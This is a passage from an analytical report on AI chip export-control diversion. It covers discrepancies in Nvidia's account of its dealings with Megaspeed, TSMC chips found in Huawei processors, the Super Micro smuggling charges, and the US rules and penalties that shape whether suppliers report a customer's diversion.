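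Meeks was summarising nine hours of testimony for reporters, so he may have simplified it. Nvidia responded that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's. But the company had begun looking for a chief compliance officer only two weeks earlier, which fits Meeks's account better than the idea of an established system led by Teter.

### When and why the sales stopped

Nvidia acted against Megaspeed at some point in 2025, but its executives and the government have since given different accounts of when and why.

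| Who gave the account | When they gave it | When sales stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teter, to a White House official (Stanciuc) | About August 2026 | — | Bad publicity about Alice Huang |
| Nvidia spokesman (Stanciuc) | November 2026 | June 2025 | — |
| Department of Commerce and Department of Justice | 16 November 2026 | June 2025 | — |
| Huang, to the House (NPR) | 1 December 2026 | 2025 | He did not know |
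| Teter, to the House (House Foreign Affairs Committee) | 2 December 2026 | October 2025 | — |
| Huang, to the Senate (Mollman) | 3 December 2026 | June 2025 | Megaspeed seemed to resist inspection |

Both dates could be right if staff put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list in June and Teter ordered a stricter block in October. But the June listing would then have left something for Teter to block, so it would have been weaker than the complete ban on sales and shipments that Nvidia's spokesman described.

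The reasons are harder to reconcile. On 1 December Huang said he had learned of the listing only afterwards and did not know why his company had made it. Two days later he told the Senate that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where Nvidia's people felt Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He may have asked his staff in between. Teter had given a different reason in the summer, bad publicity, although a company can have more than one reason for dropping a customer and may choose which one to mention.

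If Huang's Senate account is right, it casts doubt on what Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025. By then Nvidia would have known for five months that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to show inspectors some of its equipment. Yet it said that everything was in its place, and apparently did not mention the boxes. Megaspeed may have let the inspectors look in the meantime, but then Huang would have had good reason to tell the senators, because it would have helped his case.

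The GB300s that reached Malaysia in November 2025 are the best evidence that the halt did not work. Nvidia's spokesman said that Commerce had since allowed the company to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but $787 million worth of new chips can hardly be spare parts. Some may have been ordered before the halt. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers supplying Southeast Asia about a sales block, though he may have meant a later block on other companies linked to Alice Huang. If the server makers did not know about the earlier halt either, they could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders in good faith.

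Nvidia sells largely through other companies, so a "no sell" list that stays inside Nvidia stops only direct sales. This matters for any system that relies on a chipmaker's own decisions. Bloomberg found in November 2026 that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. This may have been an oversight, but a server maker that checked Megaspeed's standing with Nvidia would have found an endorsement.

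### What Nvidia told the government

In November 2025 Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and that the government had said no. This is Nvidia's best defence, because a company that takes its doubts to the authorities and follows their answer has done much of what one would want.

The strength of this defence depends on whether Nvidia told the officials, when it asked, that Megaspeed had seemed to be hiding boxes. If they knew, they share the blame for any chips diverted later, but if they didn't, their answer does little to defend Nvidia. Huang could not tell the Senate whether Nvidia had informed Commerce of its June 2025 concerns. The joint statement by Commerce and Justice mentions neither such a warning nor Nvidia's question. Even a well-informed official might have said no, because a company under investigation that suddenly loses its supplier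 may guess why and start destroying evidence.

Most of the contacts on record were attempts by Nvidia to get information. In 2025 Jensen Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss an investigation of her in Singapore, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS. Kessler referred him to enforcement officials, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

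Stanciuc dates the call to Kessler to late summer 2025 and says that Teter asked whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. By Nvidia's own timeline, it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so its top lawyer was asking the government about a case against a customer that Nvidia itself had found suspicious. No published account shows that he reported those suspicions on the call. A supplier that passes on what it learns about such a case could end up warning the suspect.

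### Huang's conflict of interest

Jensen Huang had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang, and told the House that they also had business dealings. US officials believe that she was an asset of Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang says that he never suspected it and never gave her confidential information. Whether or not the allegation is true, the relationship affects how far Nvidia's checks can be trusted, because it gave the head of the company a private reason to think well of a customer that his staff were supposed to be inspecting.

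Huang testified that he was in "sporadic" contact with her from late 2023 until a few months before the hearings. This period covers the opening of the Commerce investigation, the 2025 inspections and the decision to stop sales. In May 2026, well after that decision, she asked Nvidia for a government affairs job in China and did not get it.

No published evidence shows that Huang shielded Megaspeed from his own inspectors. If he learned of the "no sell" listing only afterwards, his staff acted against Megaspeed without asking him, which is to their credit. But when lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to make the approach to the government as a favour to Alice Huang, he answered that one "must consider the possibility".

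Teter also believes that Huang withheld information from him, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought that Teter had not known of the affair. A compliance department can work around a conflict of interest it knows about, for example by taking the decision away from the person concerned, but it could not do that here. Most chipmakers will never have this problem, but commercial ties between executives and large customers are common and can have a similar effect on staff deciding whether to press a customer for answers.

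### Whether Megaspeed diverted chips, and whether Nvidia knew

The discrepancies show that Nvidia's assurances were unreliable, but they don't prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China. A chip missing from Nvidia's count could be running lawfully in Malaysia, and an import record shows that a chip entered the country but not where it went next.

The most direct evidence of diversion is Bloomberg's report that it had traced restricted chips to a data centre in China. Senator Warren relied on such reports at the December hearing, which *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes in part. She said Huang could have counted every chip only "with his eyes closed", since Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. Matching serial numbers in Shanghai to Megaspeed's orders would come close to settling whether diversion took place,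 but until investigators do so, the claim rests on serious press reporting.

Huang's position has shifted slightly. In his written statement, he said he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, mentioned recent media reports that raised more questions, and promised to get to the bottom of it. When Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he put his belief in the present tense: "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." He also told the House that Nvidia's site visits had found nothing to support the smuggling claims, which may be true of the boxes Nvidia's staff were able to see.

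Nothing published so far shows that Nvidia knew of any diversion. Much of the evidence is consistent with Nvidia having lost track of its customer. Its sales count was wrong, its executives disagreed about who ran compliance, and its server makers may not have heard about its decisions. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, concluded after questioning Huang that "they really didn't know where the chips were ending up."

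The June 2025 episode is harder to explain as confusion. Nvidia's staff apparently suspected that Megaspeed was hiding something, and the company stopped selling to it as a result. Yet five months later, Nvidia was publicly vouching for Megaspeed's inventory. The suspicion was a reason to investigate, even though it did not amount to knowledge. The two chairmen accuse Huang of "willful blindness", which matters in export law because deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them. Investigators may struggle to establish what Huang himself knew, since he testified that he routinely deletes his messages.

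### Who found the discrepancies

Nearly all the evidence contradicting Nvidia's account came from outside the company. The Commerce Department's monitoring led to the 2024 investigation. Bloomberg found the shortfall in Nvidia's count and the November 2025 imports, and data-centre operators contradicted the list of visits. A short seller, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, also reported discrepancies.

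Reporters want a scandal, and the short seller stood to make money by convincing people that Nvidia had one. The short seller's claims deserve at least as much suspicion as Nvidia's, since both have a financial interest in being believed. But the main outside findings can be checked. Another newspaper could obtain the Malaysian trade records or ask the eight operators the same question. Nvidia hasn't published enough for anyone outside the company to repeat its inspections, so outsiders have to take its word that everything was in place.

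Nvidia should also have been far better placed than any reporter to find these problems. It knew what it had shipped to each server maker and could ask them who had bought the finished machines. Because its chips were scarce, it could have refused Megaspeed any more until it had opened every box. Either its staff didn't fully use these advantages, or they did and the company didn't publish what they found. Outsiders can't tell which, though the 50,000-chip gap in figures meant for the US government suggests that staff didn't fully use them.

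Reporters can't be relied on to catch the next case. Bloomberg could use Malaysian trade records because Megaspeed declared its chips at customs under its own name. A shell company that mislabeled its cargo would leave a much poorer record, and some countries don't open their customs data to reporters. Bloomberg also published these findings in November 2026, a year after the GB300s arrived, which would have given a smuggler ample time to move them.

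### The criminal investigation and the blacklist

The Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation of Megaspeed after the June 2025 site check. In their November 2026 joint statement, the two departments said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred", and in early December the company was still under investigation. Megaspeed's largest landlord has also dropped it as a tenant.

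On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and people who need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, says this bars the company from US-made semiconductors. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that any licence application should be denied, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that these companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not find that any of them had diverted chips.

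Unlike Nvidia's "no sell" list, the listing is public and binds every server maker and distributor that handles the chips. But it came 17 months after BIS agents had visited Megaspeed and two weeks after Bloomberg's report. In the meantime, Megaspeed's access to new chips in Malaysia depended largely on what its suppliers chose to do. BIS may have held back to protect the criminal case. Warren is less charitable, citing reports that Commerce muzzled its own investigators. Either way, the government had investigators, sales records and its own inspection by mid-2025, and it did not stop the November shipment either.

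Congress has also begun to look into the department's role. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. He could say whether Nvidia ever told his department about the boxes.

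## How diversion came to light at TSMC and Super Micro

Outsiders found most of the discrepancies at Megaspeed. Two other suppliers have faced scrutiny over products that allegedly reached barred Chinese buyers on a large scale. TSMC, which manufactures chips, learned of the problem from an outside laboratory's work and then told the US government. At Super Micro, which builds servers, compliance staff had doubts about a customer while it was still buying, but prosecutors say colleagues with an interest in the sales got around them.

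### A TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor

The Chinese company Huawei designs AI processors that compete with Nvidia's. A US trade list restricts its access to goods made with American technology, including TSMC's chips. In October 2024 it emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, had found a TSMC chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, according to The Jakarta Post (2024).

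TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs. This chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company affiliated with Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency mining equipment.

TSMC acted quickly once it heard about the diversion. A source told Reuters that TSMC had notified Washington about two weeks earlier, which would be around the second week of October. Taiwan's economic ministry said the customer had received no shipments since 11 October (Fortune, 2024). The story did not appear in the press until 22 October, so TSMC had some grounds for saying it had approached the Commerce Department "proactively". It was less open with the ministry, which said TSMC had reported the incident without naming the customer.

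But TSMC was reporting something that TechInsights had already found. TechInsights had the opened processor, and its business is selling such findings. If TSMC had stayed silent, the news would probably have come out within a few weeks anyway, and TSMC would have had to explain its silence as well as the chips.

Sophgo denied any link with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. It is possible, but hard to believe, that Sophgo sold its chips to a middleman without knowing where they would end up, because the chip has to work with the other parts of a Huawei processor. No court seems to have tested this.

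*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports an estimate that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. CSIS gives a lower figure of more than two million TSMC chips, which Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies. By either figure, TSMC had been producing these chips for a long time before anyone outside the company raised the alarm.

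TSMC could perhaps have noticed earlier. It had the chip's design and knew how many Sophgo was ordering. It could also have bought a Huawei processor and opened it, as TechInsights did. But it would have needed a reason to suspect Sophgo among its many customers. The ministry called the customer "an old client" that had been with TSMC since before the 2020 controls, and a supplier may well look less closely at a company it has dealt with for years.

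### What the discovery cost TSMC

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and then lost a whole class of business. *The Chip Blockade Tightens* (Harrison, 2024) reports that in November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips (designs of seven nanometres or less) to China. TSMC would probably have received the same order if it had not told the government about Sophgo, because the discovery would have come out anyway. Even so, another supplier might conclude that reporting a single bad customer is dangerous.

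The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. It was unclear then how or when it would end (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). No settlement or fine seems to have become public since. The eventual figure will indicate to other suppliers how much credit a company gets for coming forward early when an outsider has already found the evidence.

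We can infer little from this about how a chipmaker with live location data would behave. TSMC had no connection to the chips after they left its factory, and a chip that Huawei builds into its own processor runs Huawei's software, which Huawei has no reason to make report to TSMC. TSMC therefore never had to decide whether to disclose diversion that only it knew about. A chipmaker whose data showed its chips in Shenzhen might be the only party outside the smuggling ring to know, and it could stay silent for much longer. TSMC's prompt report shows that a supplier will come forward when exposure is close, but it is weak evidence that a supplier would do so if it expected no exposure.

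### The January 2025 rule on chip factories

BIS responded to the affair in January 2025 by blacklisting Sophgo and issuing the foundry due diligence rule. The rule changed what foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, must assume about their customers.

Before the rule, a foundry could largely accept a customer's description of a chip. If the customer said that it was for mining cryptocurrency and that its performance was below the limits, the foundry had to look further only if something seemed wrong. The rule reverses this starting point. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with modern technology, from the generation known as 16/14 nanometres onwards, is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It then needs a licence to send the chip to China, unless someone overcomes the presumption in one of three ways:

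- The designer is a company that BIS has approved or treats as authorised, and it attests that the chip falls below the performance limits. Authorised designers are, broadly, companies based in Taiwan or an allied country without a Chinese parent.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work.
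- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same confirmation.

For later years, BIS set higher transistor limits for products without the fast memory that AI chips use.

Transistors are a useful thing to count because a foundry can estimate their number without trusting the customer. It multiplies the area of the silicon by the density of its manufacturing process. Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre and the customer orders a chip of 300 square millimetres:

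90 million × 300 = 27 billion transistors

This chip is under the limit, but the count covers everything in the finished package. If the customer meant to join two such chips into one processor, the total would be 54 billion and the presumption would stand. It therefore matters who does the packaging, because a foundry that ships bare silicon to a packager it knows nothing about can't tell what the silicon will become part of.

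The rule also requires due diligence on customers and regular reports about them. An authorised designer that BIS has not yet fully approved must fill in a form about itself and its business. The foundry has to check the form and report to BIS on the chips it makes for that designer.

Under this arrangement, a foundry must report on customers in certain categories, whether or not anyone suspects them. It can't skip the report by giving a good customer the benefit of the doubt, and BIS can look for patterns that a single foundry would miss. If Sophgo had placed its order under this rule, it could not have vouched for its own chip because it was a Chinese designer. TSMC would have needed a licence or a trustworthy count of the transistors in the finished product.

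The rule applies only up to the packaging plant. It can catch a chip whose buyer has lied about what it is, as Sophgo allegedly did, but it doesn't stop a buyer in Malaysia from lawfully buying a chip known to be restricted and then sending it on to China. A front company in an allied country could also attest falsely, although investigators could later use its signed statement against it.

### The charges over Super Micro's servers

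The servers in the Super Micro case were the second kind of product. The dispute was about who was buying them, not whether they held restricted chips.

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder of Super Micro, a board member and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". They are charged with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States.

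Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the US and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had them repackaged and sent to China. False documents named Company-1 as the final user so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

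Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the indictment. At least $510 million worth, a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The three defendants are now in very different positions:

- Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He did so under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027.
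- Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027.
- Chang, whom the Justice Department described as a fugitive in March, had still not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that no diversion occurred, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did. A defendant who has made a deal with prosecutors also has something to gain from helping them.

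### How insiders allegedly got past the company's checks

It isn't clear who first discovered the scheme. The Justice Department credits the FBI and BIS in its announcement but does not explain what first alerted them. The earliest suspicion described so far came from inside Super Micro. As Company-1's purchases grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

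If this is right, the first stage of the company's own detection worked. Staff saw that a customer was buying more than it could easily explain, and they acted before any outsider made a public accusation. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted and to undermine the audits, in part by arranging for a "friendly" auditor. The defendants and their associates also allegedly misled the company's auditors, who inspected Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department officials who inspected it in December, by which time the real servers had supposedly been in China for some time.

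Liaw's position would have made this easier. His job was to bring in business, and he was also a founder and a director, so an employee who blocked Company-1's orders was opposing one of the most senior people in the company. Super Micro's chief financial officer, David Weigand, had also served as chief compliance officer, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*. Companies do combine these posts, but a chief financial officer is poorly placed to stop large sales because he or she answers for the company's results.

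Super Micro had looked into its exports once before, in 2024, when a board committee reviewed 11 export transactions after the company's auditor, EY, resigned. According to Fortune (2026), the committee saw no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls or knew that products might be diverted. Prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then, having begun in about October 2023.

Eleven transactions is a small sample. Suppose that one in twenty of the company's restricted exports was going astray and that the committee picked its transactions at random. The chance of missing every bad one would be:

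0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

The committee would probably have found nothing. Even if it had picked one of Company-1's orders, it might have missed the diversion, since the paperwork allegedly showed a legitimate final user. The company's description of the review to investors mentioned Russia but not China, so the committee may have been looking mainly for a different problem. It could have done honest work and still wrongly reassured the company.

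### Super Micro's claim to be a victim

Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The company cut ties with all three defendants and, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, said it had cooperated with investigators. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that the company was a victim.

In August 2026, Super Micro reported the results of a second internal investigation (Supermicro, 2026). It said the investigators had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme, and had not found that the company "directly sold" restricted products to known restricted parties.

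Both findings are narrower than they sound. Liaw was a senior vice president and director until March, so the word "current" excludes him. The alleged scheme ran through Company-1, so the statement about direct sales would be true even if prosecutors proved everything in the indictment. The company also dismissed or disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, but did not say how many or what they had done. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein took the announcement to mean "nothing to see here", according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

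The company's claim to be a victim has some force. If the allegations are true, insiders lied to its compliance team, and it now bears many of the consequences. It has received a grand jury subpoena that covers its compliance programme and internal controls as well as Liaw, and it faces inquiries from BIS and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. But the company also took in the revenue from Company-1's orders, so while the sales lasted, its short-term interest was much the same as the defendants' alleged interest. Their interests differed over the risk of discovery, which the company would have to live with long after the orders had counted towards someone's sales record.

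The company has not been charged, though in a case like this one would normally expect a charge against the company as well, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Prosecutors may have accepted that the compliance team was deceived, or they may not have finished investigating. The grand jury subpoena is a reason not to rule out the second explanation.

### The charges in Taiwan

A smaller case in Taiwan raises the same problem of insiders, this time at Nvidia as well. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia and two people from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, while another 56 never left Taiwan.

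The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager, whom they identify only by the family name Chang, was the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to help resolve the allegations.

According to prosecutors, staff had to visit any customer who bought more than eight such servers. One batch in the case, sent through Japan and Hong Kong, contained exactly eight. This may be a coincidence, but someone inside a supplier would know the threshold and could advise a buyer not to exceed it.

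Super Micro's part in this case looks better than in the American one. The company says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. According to Chen (2026), in *Supermicro*, it had described itself in July as a cooperating party and blamed any misconduct on individual employees, whom it had suspended. If its cooperation did lead to the arrests, this is an example of a supplier helping to expose its own staff. But Super Micro cooperated after the American indictment, when it badly needed to show that it could be trusted and, like TSMC, had little to gain from keeping quiet.

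### Refusing a customer and reporting one

Suppliers' checks sometimes stop smugglers. In another American case from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its background checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia took this as proof that its process "works well".

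It is fair evidence that Nvidia turns some suspicious buyers away. But refusing a stranger before a sale is easier than acting against an existing customer, because the supplier loses only an order it had not counted on and has no past sales to that buyer to explain. Sophgo was already a TSMC customer, and Company-1 spent about $2.5 billion with Super Micro. By the time anyone had strong grounds for suspicion, both suppliers had years of sales to explain.

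### What live location data would have changed at Super Micro

Location data would probably have made the alleged deception harder, because a chip's signed reply is more difficult to fake than a server in a warehouse. A signed reply from a chip in China would have been much stronger evidence than a large order or an odd lease. But the indictment covers three Nvidia chips, and Fleet Intelligence can verify the identity of only one of them, the B200.

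Company-1 was supposedly keeping the servers in storage, which would also have explained why their chips had never reported. Compliance staff would have had to decide how long thousands of chips could go without reporting. They would have been in roughly the same position as when they put holds on the shipments, with good grounds for suspicion and a senior colleague who wanted the orders to go through. Better data would have strengthened their case, but they still could not have overruled him.

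A chipmaker could reduce this danger by sending alerts to people whom the sales side can't overrule or even identify. It could also record who closes each alert and why, so that an insider who explained away a missing shipment would leave evidence. These measures protect a company against its own staff, but they assume that executives want to know about diversion and would report it. We can't tell from the Super Micro case whether that assumption holds, because the server maker had no live data and its compliance team was allegedly working from false information. At a chipmaker with accurate data, executives would decide whether to report a large customer, and they would understand the evidence and know how much the customer was worth.

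## US export penalties and the choice between reporting and not looking

Under current US law, executives who learn that a large customer has diverted chips can mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the government. They may not keep dealing in the diverted chips, and their company can get a lower penalty by disclosing its own violations. But the company's liability for what a customer does usually depends on what the company knew, so it can also protect itself by not finding out.

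### What counts as knowing

A company that ships a restricted chip to a barred buyer without a licence has broken the rules, and BIS can fine it even for an honest mistake. Judging the seller is harder when it could lawfully sell the chip to a buyer in Malaysia, and that buyer then sent it to China. Whether the seller also broke the rules usually depends on whether it knew of the violation or had strong reason to know, a test called the knowledge standard.

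Under this standard, a company knows a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials may infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A chipmaker therefore can't excuse itself by saying that nobody had proved the chips were in China.

In its guidance on the standard, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies to first look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest goods are going to the wrong place or user. A company that sees one should ask questions before going ahead. Without a red flag, it may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate further. BIS also warns companies not to blind themselves by cutting off information that would normally reach them.

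This guidance applies quite differently to a chipmaker that tracks its chips than to one that doesn't. If every chip sends the chipmaker a daily location report, that information arrives in the normal course of business, and managers would take a serious risk by telling staff to ignore it. A chipmaker that never built location reporting has not cut off any information, because it never received the reports.

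It can also be unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. Export Law Blog discussed a case in which an employee, Gormley, had plainly acted with knowledge, and argued that his employer should not count as knowing unless senior managers had ignored red flags. BIS need not accept that view, but if it did, executives would be safer if their engineers' bad news never reached them.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, a company that knows a chip was part of a violation may not sell, store, transport, finance or "otherwise service" it. For a chipmaker this would rule out repairs and probably software support. The ban also covers goods when the company knows a violation is about to occur, so a chipmaker that has caught a customer diverting one batch can't safely ship the next. To keep servicing the diverted chips, the chipmaker has to tell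 BIS about the violation and ask for permission, but it can also comply with the ban by ending service without telling anyone.

### No general duty to report a customer

US export regulations impose no general duty to report another party's diversion. A person who learns of a violation "may notify" the enforcement office of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but BIS states expressly that this is not a reporting requirement. BIS warns only that it may grant licences it should have refused if violations go unreported.

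The same regulations do require American companies to report certain requests to join foreign boycotts. A US chipmaker may therefore have to tell BIS if a buyer asks it to certify that its goods contain nothing from Israel, but it does not have to tell BIS if that buyer sends a thousand chips to Shenzhen.

Some narrower duties could still oblige a chipmaker to report. The most important is the duty to correct statements it has already made to BIS. Suppose it wrote in a licence application that its chips would stay in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. It must notify BIS in writing immediately if it receives information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that this has changed or may change. This duty has mattered more since BIS extended its licence requirements in November 2026, because a chipmaker now makes more statements that it has to keep correct. This provision still does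 not require it to look for information that would contradict them.

BIS can also attach a reporting duty to a licence or to a class of goods, as it did for foundries in 2025. An older example concerns Libya, where some American goods had probably arrived illegally before the US ended its comprehensive embargo in 2004. BIS lets companies service some of these goods without a licence, but they must report within 90 days everything they know about how the goods got there. So export law already has some precedent for a duty to report somebody else's past diversion.

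Voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own possible violation, made in the hope of a smaller penalty. A chipmaker deceived by a customer may have no violation of its own to disclose. In 2023 BIS clarified its policy on self-disclosure and on reports about others, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. When a company's tip about someone else leads to enforcement, BIS will count it in the company's favour if the company ever faces a case itself. This credit gives an exporter very little reason to report others unless it expects trouble over its own record.

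### The maximum penalty and the discount for disclosure

For each violation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may impose a civil penalty of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $364,992 in 2024, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), and it rises with inflation. Nvidia's GB300s cost about $45,000 each, so twice the value exceeds the fixed sum for a shipment of five or more. For AI chips, the limit is therefore nearly always twice the value of the transaction. BIS determines that value from invoices and similar documents, according to its penalty guidelines as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

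BIS can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting. An export ban would hurt a large chipmaker far more than a fine, but it would also cut off lawful buyers around the world, so the company may doubt that BIS would impose one. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. They reach $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The guidelines set no fixed discount for self-disclosure. Before September 2024, they gave percentage ranges for some kinds of mitigation and capped penalties in cases that were not egregious. A company that disclosed a non-egregious $100 million violation would have paid at most $125,000. BIS concluded that such small penalties gave companies little reason to invest in compliance, and removed the caps and the ranges.

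In the same rule, BIS classified a company's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty, but not above the statutory maximum. The factor therefore adds nothing when the company would have paid the maximum anyway. It also applies only to a company that found a violation and chose not to disclose it, so it doesn't cover one that never looked.

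A company gets the credit only if BIS receives its disclosure before the government has learned much the same information from another source and begun an inquiry. Senior management must also have authorised the disclosure, so the company gets no credit under this policy if an engineer calls BIS on his own initiative.

Recent cases suggest how much disclosure can reduce a penalty. The German engineering group Bosch disclosed violations, and BIS, which alleged 109, halved the company's penalty to $36 million, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Justice Department declined to prosecute. Exyte, which also disclosed, paid $1.5 million against a maximum of over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Most companies that disclose fare better than these two. BIS has said that it closed nearly all past disclosures with a warning letter or no action,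 according to Troutman Pepper Locke. But most disclosures presumably concern small errors, and a chipmaker disclosing a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars could hardly count on a warning letter.

Criminal enforcement is more lenient. Under a March 2026 Justice Department policy, prosecutors will presumptively not charge a company that discloses a violation, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*.

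It is uncertain how much companies respond to such inducements. BIS introduced a faster process for minor disclosures in 2022, but by the following spring it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Less than a year had passed, though, and easier paperwork matters less than the size of the penalty.

### When reporting pays

A simple calculation shows when a chipmaker that has broken the rules itself, for example by selling despite red flags, would save money by disclosing. Let:

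- q be the chance that the authorities find out if the company stays silent;
- P be the penalty it would then pay;
- M be the profit it would lose on future sales if it reported;
- r be the share of the penalty still due after disclosure.

Silence has an expected cost of qP. Reporting costs M + rP. Reporting therefore pays when

qP > M + rP

or, dividing both sides by P, when

q > M/P + r

Suppose the chips were worth $787 million, the value of Megaspeed's GB300 imports in November 2025. Suppose also that reporting would lose the company another order of the same size, with a 70 percent margin, and that BIS would impose the maximum penalty. These figures are illustrative and are not a claim about what Nvidia, Megaspeed or any other company did.

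M = 0.70 × $787 million ≈ $551 million

P = 2 × $787 million = $1,574 million

M/P ≈ 0.35

If disclosure removes the whole penalty, reporting pays only when the chance of discovery exceeds 35 percent. If half the penalty is still due, as it was for Bosch, the chance must exceed 85 percent. The size of the order makes no difference, because both the lost profit and the maximum penalty grow with it. The number of further orders at stake matters a great deal:

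| Further orders lost by reporting | No penalty after disclosure | A quarter still due | Half still due |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reporting pays at any chance of discovery | Above 25% | Above 50% |
| One | Above 35% | Above 60% | Above 85% |
| Two | Above 70% | Above 95% | Reporting never pays |

Epoch AI's median guess was that 25 percent of chip smuggling is detected. Investigators are presumably less likely to trace a shipment back to a violation by the supplier. Even if that chance were 25 percent, a company that expected to lose one more order by reporting would save money by staying silent, however lenient BIS was.

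The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes a silent company keeps its future sales even if the authorities find out, but the company would probably lose the customer then too. If they found out before the next order, the expected cost of silence would be q(P + M), and the two thresholds for one lost order would fall from 35 and 85 percent to about 26 and 63 percent.

The lost profit may also be smaller than $551 million. In a shortage, the company can sell the same chips to another customer. And a company that obeys the ban on further dealings will probably have to stop selling to the original customer whether it reports or not, so it should not count those sales as a cost of reporting. If reporting doesn't drive away other customers, M is close to zero and reporting pays whenever q is greater than r. If reporting halves the penalty, for example, it pays when discovery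 is more likely than not. TSMC was in roughly this position when it went to the Commerce Department in October 2024, because an outside laboratory already had the evidence.

### Why not looking can be cheaper

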